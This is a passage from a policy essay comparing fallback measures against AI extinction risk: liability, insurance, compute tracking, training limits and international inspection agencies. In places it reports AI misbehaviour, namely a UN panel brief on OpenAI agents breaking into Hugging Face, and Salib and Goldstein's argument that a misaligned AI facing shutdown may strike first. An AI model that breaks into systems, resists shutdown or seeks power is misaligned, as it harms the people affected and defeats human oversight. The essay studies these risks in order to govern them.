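Insurers are moving away from covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Many existing policies still cover AI because they predate the exclusions. A few specialist insurers explicitly cover AI, but with limits of only $25 million to $50 million per customer, enough to compensate for at most five deaths at $10 million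 each. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. In its October stock-market filing, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026) and said that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

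Insurers had similar trouble with cyberattacks in the 2010s and adapted by raising prices, narrowing cover and collecting data, as Semafor noted. But CSIS says the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers learned from a steady supply of claims, which extinction would not provide. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls extinction "obviously (commercially) uninsurable".

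Insurers do not sell $100 billion of cover, so a law requiring that much would for now act as a ban, except for companies rich enough to insure themselves. Requiring only as much as insurers sell would do very little to reduce extinction risk. The legislature would therefore be deciding how much danger to allow when it set the required amount.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government sell the missing insurance itself. The government couldn't pay out after extinction either, but the company would pay its premium beforehand, so the incentive wouldn't depend on anyone surviving. For the one-in-a-million risk above, a fair premium would be $80 billion. But officials would have to estimate the risk before the model's release. Weil points out, when discussing taxes on risky AI, that a government that could measure the danger that well could simply decide whether to allow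 the model.

Friedman would instead make rival companies pay whatever damages the responsible company couldn't. A competitor's recklessness would then be a financial threat, so each company would have a reason to watch the others and share safety tools. This could help with the race between companies, but even the whole industry couldn't cover the damages from extinction.

### Rewards for informants and rights for AI systems

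Another proposal is to punish dangerous research whether or not it causes an accident. The economist Robin Hanson set out the general idea in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, in which insurers pay offenders' fines and the money goes to whoever reports the crime. Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* applies this to AI. Any employee could become rich by reporting a forbidden training run, so a company would struggle to keep one secret.

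Under Hanson's rule, the fine equals the expected harm divided by the chance of detection. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* puts the harm from a one-in-a-million extinction risk at about $82 billion and admits that nobody could pay such a fine. It argues that a fine of $1 million per person, repeated daily if necessary, would be enough to make talented researchers choose other careers. That is plausible, but the scheme amounts to a ban with private enforcement. It needs a precise definition of forbidden research, and the site would leave that definition "a little fuzzy". Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* also concedes that projects could move to countries without the fines.

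Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, propose changing the incentives of the AI systems themselves. They argue that humans and a misaligned AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, because humans want to switch the AI off and each side has a reason to strike first. Threatening to punish the AI adds no deterrence if it already expects humans to shut it down. A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it.

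One proposed solution is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and bring basic tort claims. An AI might trade a cancer treatment for computing power to use for its own goals. If humans and AIs both expected to gain from many such trades, peace would be worth more to each than attacking the other. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

The authors accept that these rights might help AI systems gain power, and that the argument fails once humans have nothing useful to trade. They expect that point to come late, because even an AI that is better at everything may gain by leaving the less valuable work to people. But for peace to last, trade must also be worth more to the AI than the land, energy and computing power it could take by force. That is hardest to guarantee with a superintelligence, which could take them easily.

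### Which proposals need a statute

A proposal that needs a new act of Congress is not a true fallback. State legislatures could adopt some of these rules without Congress, but they would still have to pass a law.

| Proposal | Possible without a new statute? |
|---|---|
| Negligence suits | Yes, under current law |
| Strict liability for frontier AI | Yes, if courts call the activity abnormally dangerous |
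| Punitive damages for near misses | In principle, but courts would have to change long-standing rules |
| Compulsory or government insurance | No |
| Rivals sharing unpaid damages | No |
| Fines paid to informants | No |
| Contract and property rights for AI systems | Almost certainly not |

### How liability and insurance do on the four tests

Liability is enforceable against foreign developers only if courts can seize their assets. A Chinese company with few American assets could ignore an American judgment, and Weil doubts that a treaty to enforce such judgments is feasible. Governments that build AI are usually immune from lawsuits.

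The prospect of a lawsuit can influence a company before it trains a model, which is when that influence is needed. But judges can't set new rules until a case reaches them, and if AI improves very fast, the first cases may not finish in time. A model that a company uses only in-house may also harm no outsider until it escapes control.

Liability for damages makes dangerous work more expensive without forbidding it. A company that expects superintelligence to bring it enormous wealth or power may accept the risk of bankruptcy. Compulsory insurance would restrain companies more, since a company without insurance would have to stop.

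Liability could last for decades, because it has no expiry date and doesn't depend on any company staying ahead of its competitors. But legislators can take it away. In 2005 Congress shielded gun makers from liability for crimes committed with their products, and a powerful AI industry could ask for the same protection.

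## Tracking and limiting computing power

A company willing to risk bankruptcy still needs thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model. A government that knew where those chips were and what they were being used for could stop a dangerous training run by cutting off access to them.

### Why chips are the favoured point of control

Anyone with a model's code or weights can copy them and send them across a border almost for free, but chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship, house and power. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in all areas.) Aguirre thinks chips are easier to manage than uranium because manufacturers can build security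 features into them, as they already do with phones.

Few companies design or manufacture advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of those sold outside China, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. One Nvidia H100, a common yardstick for computing power, costs about $40,000, so anyone who buys thousands of them does so deliberately.

### The parts of a compute regime

Tracking computing power starts with finding the chips that already exist, and no government is known to have a complete count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, intelligence work, inspections and tips from insiders to find them.

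Even a manufacturer can struggle to track one customer's chips. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, and found about 86,000 of them, leaving more than a third unaccounted for. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

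New chips are easier to track because they come from a few factories. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's preferred plan, would make chip factories, buyers and data centres register with the government and accept inspections. Scott Alexander explains in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten, that buyers would need permission to resell chips. The United States licenses many chip exports but keeps no such register of chips sold at home.

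Developers would also have to report large training runs. In Europe, companies must already tell the European Commission when a model passes 10^25 FLOP. The United States had a reporting rule until Trump cancelled Biden's order. Aguirre would start with the European threshold and ask for good-faith estimates every quarter, then gradually demand stronger proof. Eventually, each model output would carry a cryptographic record of the computing power behind it.

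Inspectors need to check the figures that companies report, and the hardest thing to check is whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Training traditionally needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates, while a small group of chips can run a finished model on its own. An inspector could therefore try to distinguish the two by measuring how much data moves between groups of chips. This is getting harder because companies now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and learn from the results, and most of that work is running the model. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, then replace some inspections with tamper-resistant features on the chips once these exist.

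Location reporting is probably the hardware feature closest to use. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A slow connection can make a chip look further away than it is, but a distant chip can't reply sooner than the speed of light allows.

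The industry has given mixed messages about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called a proposed tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

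Other features would limit what a chip can do. A chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster. It could also stop after a set amount of work until a regulator sent a new permission code, so the regulator could switch a model off by withholding the code. These features are still designs, but they build on methods that phone makers routinely use. Aguirre believes current AI chips already have the hardware for a first version. Plan A's version would let either the United States or China halt the chips at any time. Alexander is more cautious about that version and notes that cruder off switches may have to do until the technology is ready.

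### The arithmetic of a training limit

The size of a training run is the number of chips times the useful operations each chip does per second times the number of seconds. An H100 can in theory do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. Real training runs waste much of that, so 10^15 is a reasonable round figure.

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. It also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. (An H100-equivalent is whatever amount of hardware matches one H100.) Sixteen of them do 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, which gives:

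- 10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week
- 10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the reporting rule within days but would need two years to complete a banned run. By the same calculation, that delay shrinks quickly as clusters get larger.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
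|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 198 years |
| 130 | 21 hours | 3 months | 24 years |
| 760 | 4 hours | 15 days | 4 years |
| 13,000 | 13 minutes | 21 hours | 3 months |

The last column uses California's threshold for frontier models. To reach it in three months, a developer needs chips worth about $500 million and a large building to house them, which would be hard to hide. A run of 10^24 operations in the same time takes 130 chips, worth about $5 million. Enforcing the MIRI limit would therefore mean finding clusters about a hundredth the size of those that frontier training requires.

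MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the model becomes dangerous. Some models already released exceed the limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Aguirre proposes a starting cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. That cap would be far easier to police but would permit much more capable models.

### How better methods weaken a fixed limit

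Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their plausible range was 5 to 14 months. If *L* is the legal limit and *h* the halving time, then after a time *t* a developer who stays within the limit can match a run of this size using the original methods:

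*E* = *L* × 2^(*t*/*h*)

If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run 2.8 times larger today after one year, and one 23 times larger after three. After about four and a half years, it would match a run of 10^26 FLOP today. At the ends of Ho's range of halving times, that would take just under three years or almost eight. These estimates are based on past progress, and AI now does part of the research. If that shortened the halving time to four months, the limit would weaken by the same factor of 100 in a little over two years.

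Small training runs may improve more slowly than this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) traced most of the gains to methods that help more as the computation grows, and found that small models benefited much less than people had assumed. A low limit might therefore remain effective for longer than the formula implies.

Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but this soon becomes intrusive. To cancel out three years of progress at the eight-month rate, they would have to divide every threshold by 23. The 16-chip allowance would shrink to less than one chip. Computing power also gets about 30% cheaper each year, according to Alexander. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If that trend held, the same power would cost about $84,000 five years later, and many more people could afford it.

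The alternative is to slow down the research. The MIRI draft would ban some work on better training methods, because a limit on hardware can't last long without such a ban. But a new method can be a few lines of code or an idea in someone's head, so a research ban lacks the main advantage of chip controls, which is that inspectors can count chips.

### What chip controls have achieved

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, mainly to limit China's military and commercial AI. It has since relaxed some of the limits, including by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in December 2025. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

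The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, set the licensing conditions for those sales in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chipmakers have to vet their customers and their customers' customers, and send chips to an outside laboratory to confirm their performance. A tracking regime would need much the same paperwork.

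Until last month, Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips in another country. A new rule, in force since 19 November, limits this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of a chip's power. An H100 counts for roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That many chips could pass MIRI's limit in about two weeks, but would take four years to complete a run of 10^26 operations (see the table above).

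Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters are in the United States. The rental rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A larger gap is that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*.

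Nanos and colleagues cite reports that, within weeks, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. It is too early to tell how much computing power Chinese developers have lost.

Smuggling is the other way round the controls, and several kinds of evidence suggest it is extensive. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and trade data to trace likely smuggling routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia.

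*No Red Flags*, by analysts at SemiAnalysis, puts the total much higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That would be enough power for about a million H100s, at roughly 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling. The estimate relies partly on customs categories that include ordinary servers, although the average price of the shipments, $350,000 to $450,000 each, suggests that many were AI machines. SemiAnalysis sells data on this trade, and outsiders cannot check its private sources. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

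None of these figures comes from counting chips, and several companies accused of smuggling deny it. But even the lowest estimate is large compared with the limits that safety advocates propose. If the $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian records consisted entirely of chips at $40,000 each, it would amount to 80,000 chips, while 130 chips would reach MIRI's limit in three months.

Export controls were also never designed to stop superintelligence. BIS (2026) says the November rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote access, and American companies can buy as many chips as they can afford. The controls help with extinction risk mainly if they lengthen the American lead and somebody then uses the extra time to slow down. They also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which American officials would find much harder to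 track.

### What needs an act of Congress

The executive branch can do much alone. The November rule took effect three days after officials made it public. It regulates shipments and transfers of hardware, so it avoids the legal doubt about remote access that weakened the order against Anthropic. Morrison Foerster still considers some of the rule's claims about earlier rental deals contestable. The president might also revive Biden's reporting rule for large training runs.

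Like other executive actions, such rules are easy to undo. The Biden-era rule on model weights would also have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips, but the Trump administration dropped it in 2025, and the November rule formally removed most of it.

Export law also covers only exports. A cap on training inside the United States would almost certainly need a statute, because the existing powers that might allow one are untested. Aguirre suggests an executive order could set the limit, but a company losing billions of dollars as a result would have a strong reason to challenge it in court.

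Congress is closer to passing a law that tracks chips than one that limits training. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to show whether they had been diverted, and lawmakers are considering adding it to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, found weaknesses in the version that a House committee approved in March. The Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead of location signals, and the bill doesn't say that inspections must be unannounced, so a smuggler might have time to move the evidence. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. If the bill became law this month, the department could wait until December 2027, and Lifland and colleagues expect AI to match the best human AI researchers during that year.

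### Computing power at the time of use

A limit on training doesn't cover everything that makes AI dangerous. A finished model often does better on hard problems with more computation for each one, and a company with spare chips can run thousands of copies at once. A model trained before the limit took effect could therefore keep becoming more useful, including for AI research, without another large training run.

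To deal with this, Aguirre would also cap the speed at which an AI system runs, starting at 10^20 operations a second. That is the output of about 100,000 H100s, so the cap would not affect ordinary products, but it would also allow a fairly large automated research team. A much lower cap would restrict the uses that most people want to keep. Inspectors could instead check what the copies are working on, but they would then need to see far more of a company's business than its number of chips.

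### Dispersed training

A developer might try to avoid detection by spreading a training run over many small sites or ordinary computers. This is inefficient because the machines have to exchange updates over slow connections. Alexander reports that the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which is more than anyone could use secretly.

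That is reassuring if the aim is to prevent frontier-sized runs, but less so for a limit as low as MIRI's. If a frontier run takes 10^27 FLOP, then 0.1% of it is 10^24, which is where MIRI's ban begins. A good register of AI chips would still help, since dispersed runs have so far needed them too. Consumer hardware could become a problem later. At current growth rates, the world's stock of it would double by the mid-2030s, and Plan A says governments might then have to limit sales or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI.

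### Surveillance and concentrated power

Several critics of the AI Futures Project's Plan A said its chip rules would create an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replies that the rules would apply to factories and data centres, and that governments already regulate many industries this way. For example, makers of the anti-anxiety drug Xanax and the pharmacies that sell it have to register and accept inspections. Those rules inconvenience doctors and patients, but they haven't turned the United States into a police state. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move chipmaking from about the middle of the range of regulated industries to the strictest 5%, and raise chip prices by a few per cent. People wouldn't need a licence to own a phone or laptop, because those devices don't contain $40,000 chips.

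Alexander also points out that hardly anyone objected when the Trump administration introduced its vetting and testing conditions for chips in January. This is a fair charge of inconsistency against the critics, but it doesn't show that either set of rules is harmless.

The essay concedes that Plan A has drawbacks. It would end the training of new open-weight models after 2030 and might lead to temporary taxes on consumer hardware. A less idealistic government could also adopt the parts that concentrate power and leave out the parts meant to spread it, such as the requirement that companies publish their research. Alexander replies that the present race also concentrates power, because it could end with one company or government controlling the most capable AI. Plan A predicts that its approach would instead leave about ten companies, in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter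 of the leader's computing power in 2035.

The comparison with Xanax is convincing for registration and inspections but weaker for the off switch, since no drug regulator can instantly shut every pharmacy in another country. Countries that joined the scheme would have to trust both Washington and Beijing not to use the switch as a weapon, and trust the engineers to keep hackers out of it. Aguirre would reduce the risk to privacy by having the monitoring system measure only how much the chips are used, without access to the data or models on them, and by opening its software to public inspection.

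A lower limit also makes a regime more intrusive. Plan A deals with big companies and big buildings. MIRI's 16-chip allowance would already affect some universities and small firms. If regulators had to keep cutting it to make up for better methods, inspectors would eventually be looking for single machines, and the critics would have a much stronger case.

### How compute controls do on the four tests

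Tracking chips covers developers better than company promises or lawsuits do, because every frontier developer needs large numbers of advanced chips and most of those chips come from the same few suppliers. But a register run by the United States alone would miss many of the chips that smugglers have already moved and many that China makes for itself.

A compute limit can take effect before a dangerous model exists, which few other fallbacks can do. But the technology to enforce it may not be ready in time. Most chips now in use have no location reporting or remote off switch, and companies would keep using them for years after new chips had these features. Inspectors with physical access could start sooner if governments let them in.

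Limiting access to chips is unusually effective because even a determined developer can't train without them. The United States currently applies these limits almost entirely to foreign customers. American companies own the world's largest stock of AI chips, and no rule limits what they may train on them.

The weakest point of a fixed limit is how long it stays effective. At the eight-month rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would keep developers below the equivalent of today's 10^26 FLOP for about four and a half years. If the safety work takes longer than that, governments will have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the research that undermines it.

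## International agencies for AI

A government can't send inspectors into another country's data centres without that country's consent, but an international agency could send them if enough countries agreed to let it in.

The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for international AI bodies and sorts them into seven models. Four of these models bear most directly on extinction risk, and each has a well-known precedent.

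| Job | Usual precedent | What an AI version would do | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the science | The UN's climate panel (IPCC) | Assess the evidence on AI's abilities and dangers | No |
| Set and certify standards | The UN's civil aviation agency (ICAO) | Agree minimum safety rules and check that countries apply them | Only if members punish countries that fail |
| Inspect | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Check data centres and large training runs | It could report one, but governments would have to act |
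| Build jointly | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Do safety research or build advanced AI in a shared laboratory | Its own, but not a rival's |

The remaining models would give governments a place to negotiate, a way to respond to emergencies, or a means of sharing AI's benefits.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) set out an early version of this scheme and listed the likely problems. A scientific commission would have little research to summarise and might become politicised. A standards body would struggle to keep up with the technology and to give countries a reason to join. A joint safety project might not get access to the best models, and it could draw safety researchers away from the companies building them. According to the paper, monitoring would be very hard across major geopolitical divides, though rival powers might share an interest in safety.

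### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether countries, rather than companies, meet minimum standards for overseeing AI. National regulators would still deal with the companies, so governments would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors might steal secrets.

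The organisation could only grant or withhold a certificate. Its members would enforce the rules by passing laws that ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and perhaps by refusing to sell those countries chips. A country that didn't pass such laws could lose its own certificate. Punishing a cheat normally requires countries to act together, and each is tempted to leave the job to the others. This rule would weaken that temptation, because countries would have to coordinate to avoid punishing a cheat.

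The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. Its members agreed to restrict trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, and every UN member eventually joined. But industry could find affordable substitutes for most of those chemicals. A country that gave up superintelligence could still use narrower AI, which might provide many of the same benefits, but not the military advantage that governments fear a rival might gain.

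Under the proposal, the board would include countries with and without frontier developers, as well as independent experts, although a small group of countries may have to start the scheme. The United States could severely weaken it by staying out. Members would then have to refuse goods made with American AI, which might include a car whose engineers had used an American model to write its software. Few governments would agree to this, and the United States could retaliate by cutting off their supply of chips.

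The design covers only civilian AI because its proponents expect military arms control to take longer. A country could therefore exempt its most dangerous project by putting it under military command.

Trager and colleagues cite the 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists called reducing extinction risk a global priority, but they say only that their own design could reduce "a broad range of potential harms, including threats to public safety". The design needs a national law in each member country. It could make up for a missing American statute only if other countries passed their own laws and enforced them against the United States.

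### Inspecting data centres and withholding chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes pairing an inspecting agency with an agreement on chips. The agency would correspond to the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, and the agreement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts sales of nuclear material and equipment to countries that don't accept IAEA safeguards.

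Belfield's International AI Agency would write safety standards and monitor whether companies and countries followed them. It would begin by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, then try monitoring chips remotely, and eventually send auditors into the largest data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large numbers of the newest chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield argues that countries couldn't evade the export ban by stockpiling, because chips go out of date within a few years.

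The agreement would need only a few members to start working. The most important companies in the advanced chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in that chain depend on one to three companies, while each nuclear item under similar controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and not include China, because of rivalry between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the export controls and fears of espionage.

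The United States could block the scheme, since it controls many of the chip exports and is home to most of the companies the agency would inspect. The other chip-making countries could weaken it by continuing to sell chips, and China could escape it by making enough of its own.

Events since 2024 have weakened the proposal. Belfield wrote that most assessments found chip smuggling to be relatively small, but more recent estimates are much larger. The agency was also supposed to harmonise existing national rules, and the American ones rested largely on Biden's executive order, which Trump cancelled four months after the proposal was published. Belfield also acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms let developers manage with fewer chips, a problem that also weakens any fixed compute limit.

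Belfield's stated goal is secure development with "misuse minimised and benefits widely shared", not the prevention of extinction. The agency would have a duty to promote frontier AI as well as to make it safe, much as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy. The duty to promote AI would help attract members, but it would also make it hard for the agency to recommend building nothing more powerful for ten years, if that were the safe course.

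### Building advanced AI in one place

Belfield's plan also includes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training runs. It would begin with a pilot, grow, absorb the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks such a project would be more legitimate and more secure than one run by a technology company or a single country. The project could end the race between American companies, but the race with China would continue until the last step.

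Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further in 2023, proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban all other advanced AI development, jointly fund the consortium and share the benefits. Companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks.

MAGIC presents its design specifically as a way to reduce existential risk, unlike the proposals by Belfield and by Trager and colleagues. A laboratory with no competitors would have no lead to lose, so it could pause for as long as the safety work took.

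Most of the safety in this plan would come from the ban, however. If every other advanced laboratory had closed, people would be at least as safe without the consortium as with it, until somebody knew how to build superintelligence safely. The consortium mainly makes the ban easier to accept, because countries that signed the ban would share in whatever the laboratory eventually built. The proposal doesn't address whether a ban is politically feasible or what rules would enforce it. Either the United States or China could defeat the plan by refusing to join, and the companies that would have to give up their main business would lobby hard against it.

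With a single laboratory, a thief would also need to break into only one building to steal the world's most capable model. A misaligned system built there would threaten everyone, whether or not their country had joined. Members would fight over who controlled the laboratory, because control might bring enormous power. CERN has largely avoided these problems because its physicists publish their results and it never had to close anyone else's laboratory.

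Governments considered a similar idea for atomic energy. In 1946 the United States proposed that a UN authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, starting with the uranium mines. The Americans would have given up their bombs only once the system was running, but the Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Negotiators over AI would have an advantage until someone builds a superintelligence, because no country yet has one to give up.

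### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Much of an IAEA inspector's work resembles accounting. Each country under full safeguards declares the amount and location of its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors check the declaration by weighing and sampling the material, sealing containers and reviewing camera footage. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb, within about a month.

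Inspectors could not detect an illegal training run by counting or looking at the chips afterwards, because all of them would still be in their racks and look the same. Monthly visits would also be too infrequent to enforce a low limit on training compute, which a large cluster could exceed within a day. An AI agency would therefore need continuous monitoring, or records that the developer could not forge.

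Critics of the comparison also object that AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that inspectors can still find the hardware and electricity used to train it. This is a good answer for the largest training runs, but it doesn't help once a model is finished, because a thief can copy a model, which isn't possible with plutonium.

The IAEA also took a long time to build. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953 and it opened in July 1957, but governments didn't settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s. At the same pace, an AI agency that grew out of the calls at the UN in September 2026 would open in 2030 and have full inspections in about 2043. That would be far too late if Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 is right.

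Governments can sometimes move quickly. The chemical weapons agency began inspections within weeks of opening in 1997, though diplomats had spent more than a decade negotiating its treaty. Trager and colleagues wanted countries to agree on the structure of their proposed organisation within six months of a summit. Much of the technical work on testing models has begun, but inspectors also need the right to enter, which only governments can grant.

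Belfield says that most assessments consider the IAEA remarkably successful, and 178 countries belonged to it in 2024. Its two best-known failures show the limits of what inspectors can do:

- **Iraq.** Inspectors regularly visited the sites that Iraq had declared during the 1980s, while the government secretly worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. The programme's full extent came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA's members responded with a stronger inspection agreement in 1997, but countries can choose whether to accept it.
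- **North Korea.** In 1992 the agency's samples showed that North Korea's account of its plutonium was wrong. The agency reported the problem to the UN Security Council, as its rules require. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced that it was leaving the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Inspectors missed the cheating in Iraq because they looked where the government told them to look. They caught it in North Korea, but nobody with the power to stop it did. A chip register would help inspectors find cheating, since it could lead them to undeclared sites. Withholding chips might help stop a country that was caught, provided it had not already bought or made enough of them.

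The nuclear system also treats its most powerful members differently. The NPT allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep their bombs, and the IAEA does not inspect their weapons programmes. The treaty's main purpose was to stop the bomb from spreading to more countries. For AI, the greatest danger comes from the countries already in the lead, so an agency with the same exemptions would leave out the projects most likely to cause extinction. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many people count the system as a success because they once expected far more countries to get them. But nine superintelligence projects outside an agency's control would be a disaster if even one misaligned system could take over the world.

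### What exists in 2026

The closest AI equivalent to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. Its 40 experts write reports on non-military AI, which must be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. They released their first brief 13 months after the panel was established. By comparison, *International AI Institutions* cites the argument that the IPCC grew out of almost two decades of international scientific assessments.

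*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines the incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. It reports that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it occurred together in a real system. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping this incident does not guarantee that humans can keep control of more capable agents.

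Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats a company's failure as a technical mystery and pays too little attention to corporate liability. They also call the panel's working methods opaque. The criticism of the brief is only partly fair, because the panel names neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson in its own summary. But it does point to a weakness of the scientific model, in which experts can describe a danger without anyone being held accountable for it.

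The panel's reports inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum where governments and others discuss AI policy. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules.

National testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute cooperate through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The European Union and ten countries, including the United States but not China, agreed to form it in 2024. Its members compare testing methods. Belfield hoped it would grow into an inspection agency, but so far it has no authority over any company or government.

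On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The signatories included leaders from Germany, Canada and Singapore, but none from the United States or China. The day after the signing, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

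Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council that Wednesday. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Amodei said AI could threaten humanity as a whole if people managed it poorly. Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026) describes the two as asking for government action instead of self-regulation. According to Aguirre, the speakers wanted international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. In 2023 Altman and two colleagues had gone further, writing that superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA, with the power to inspect systems and require audits.

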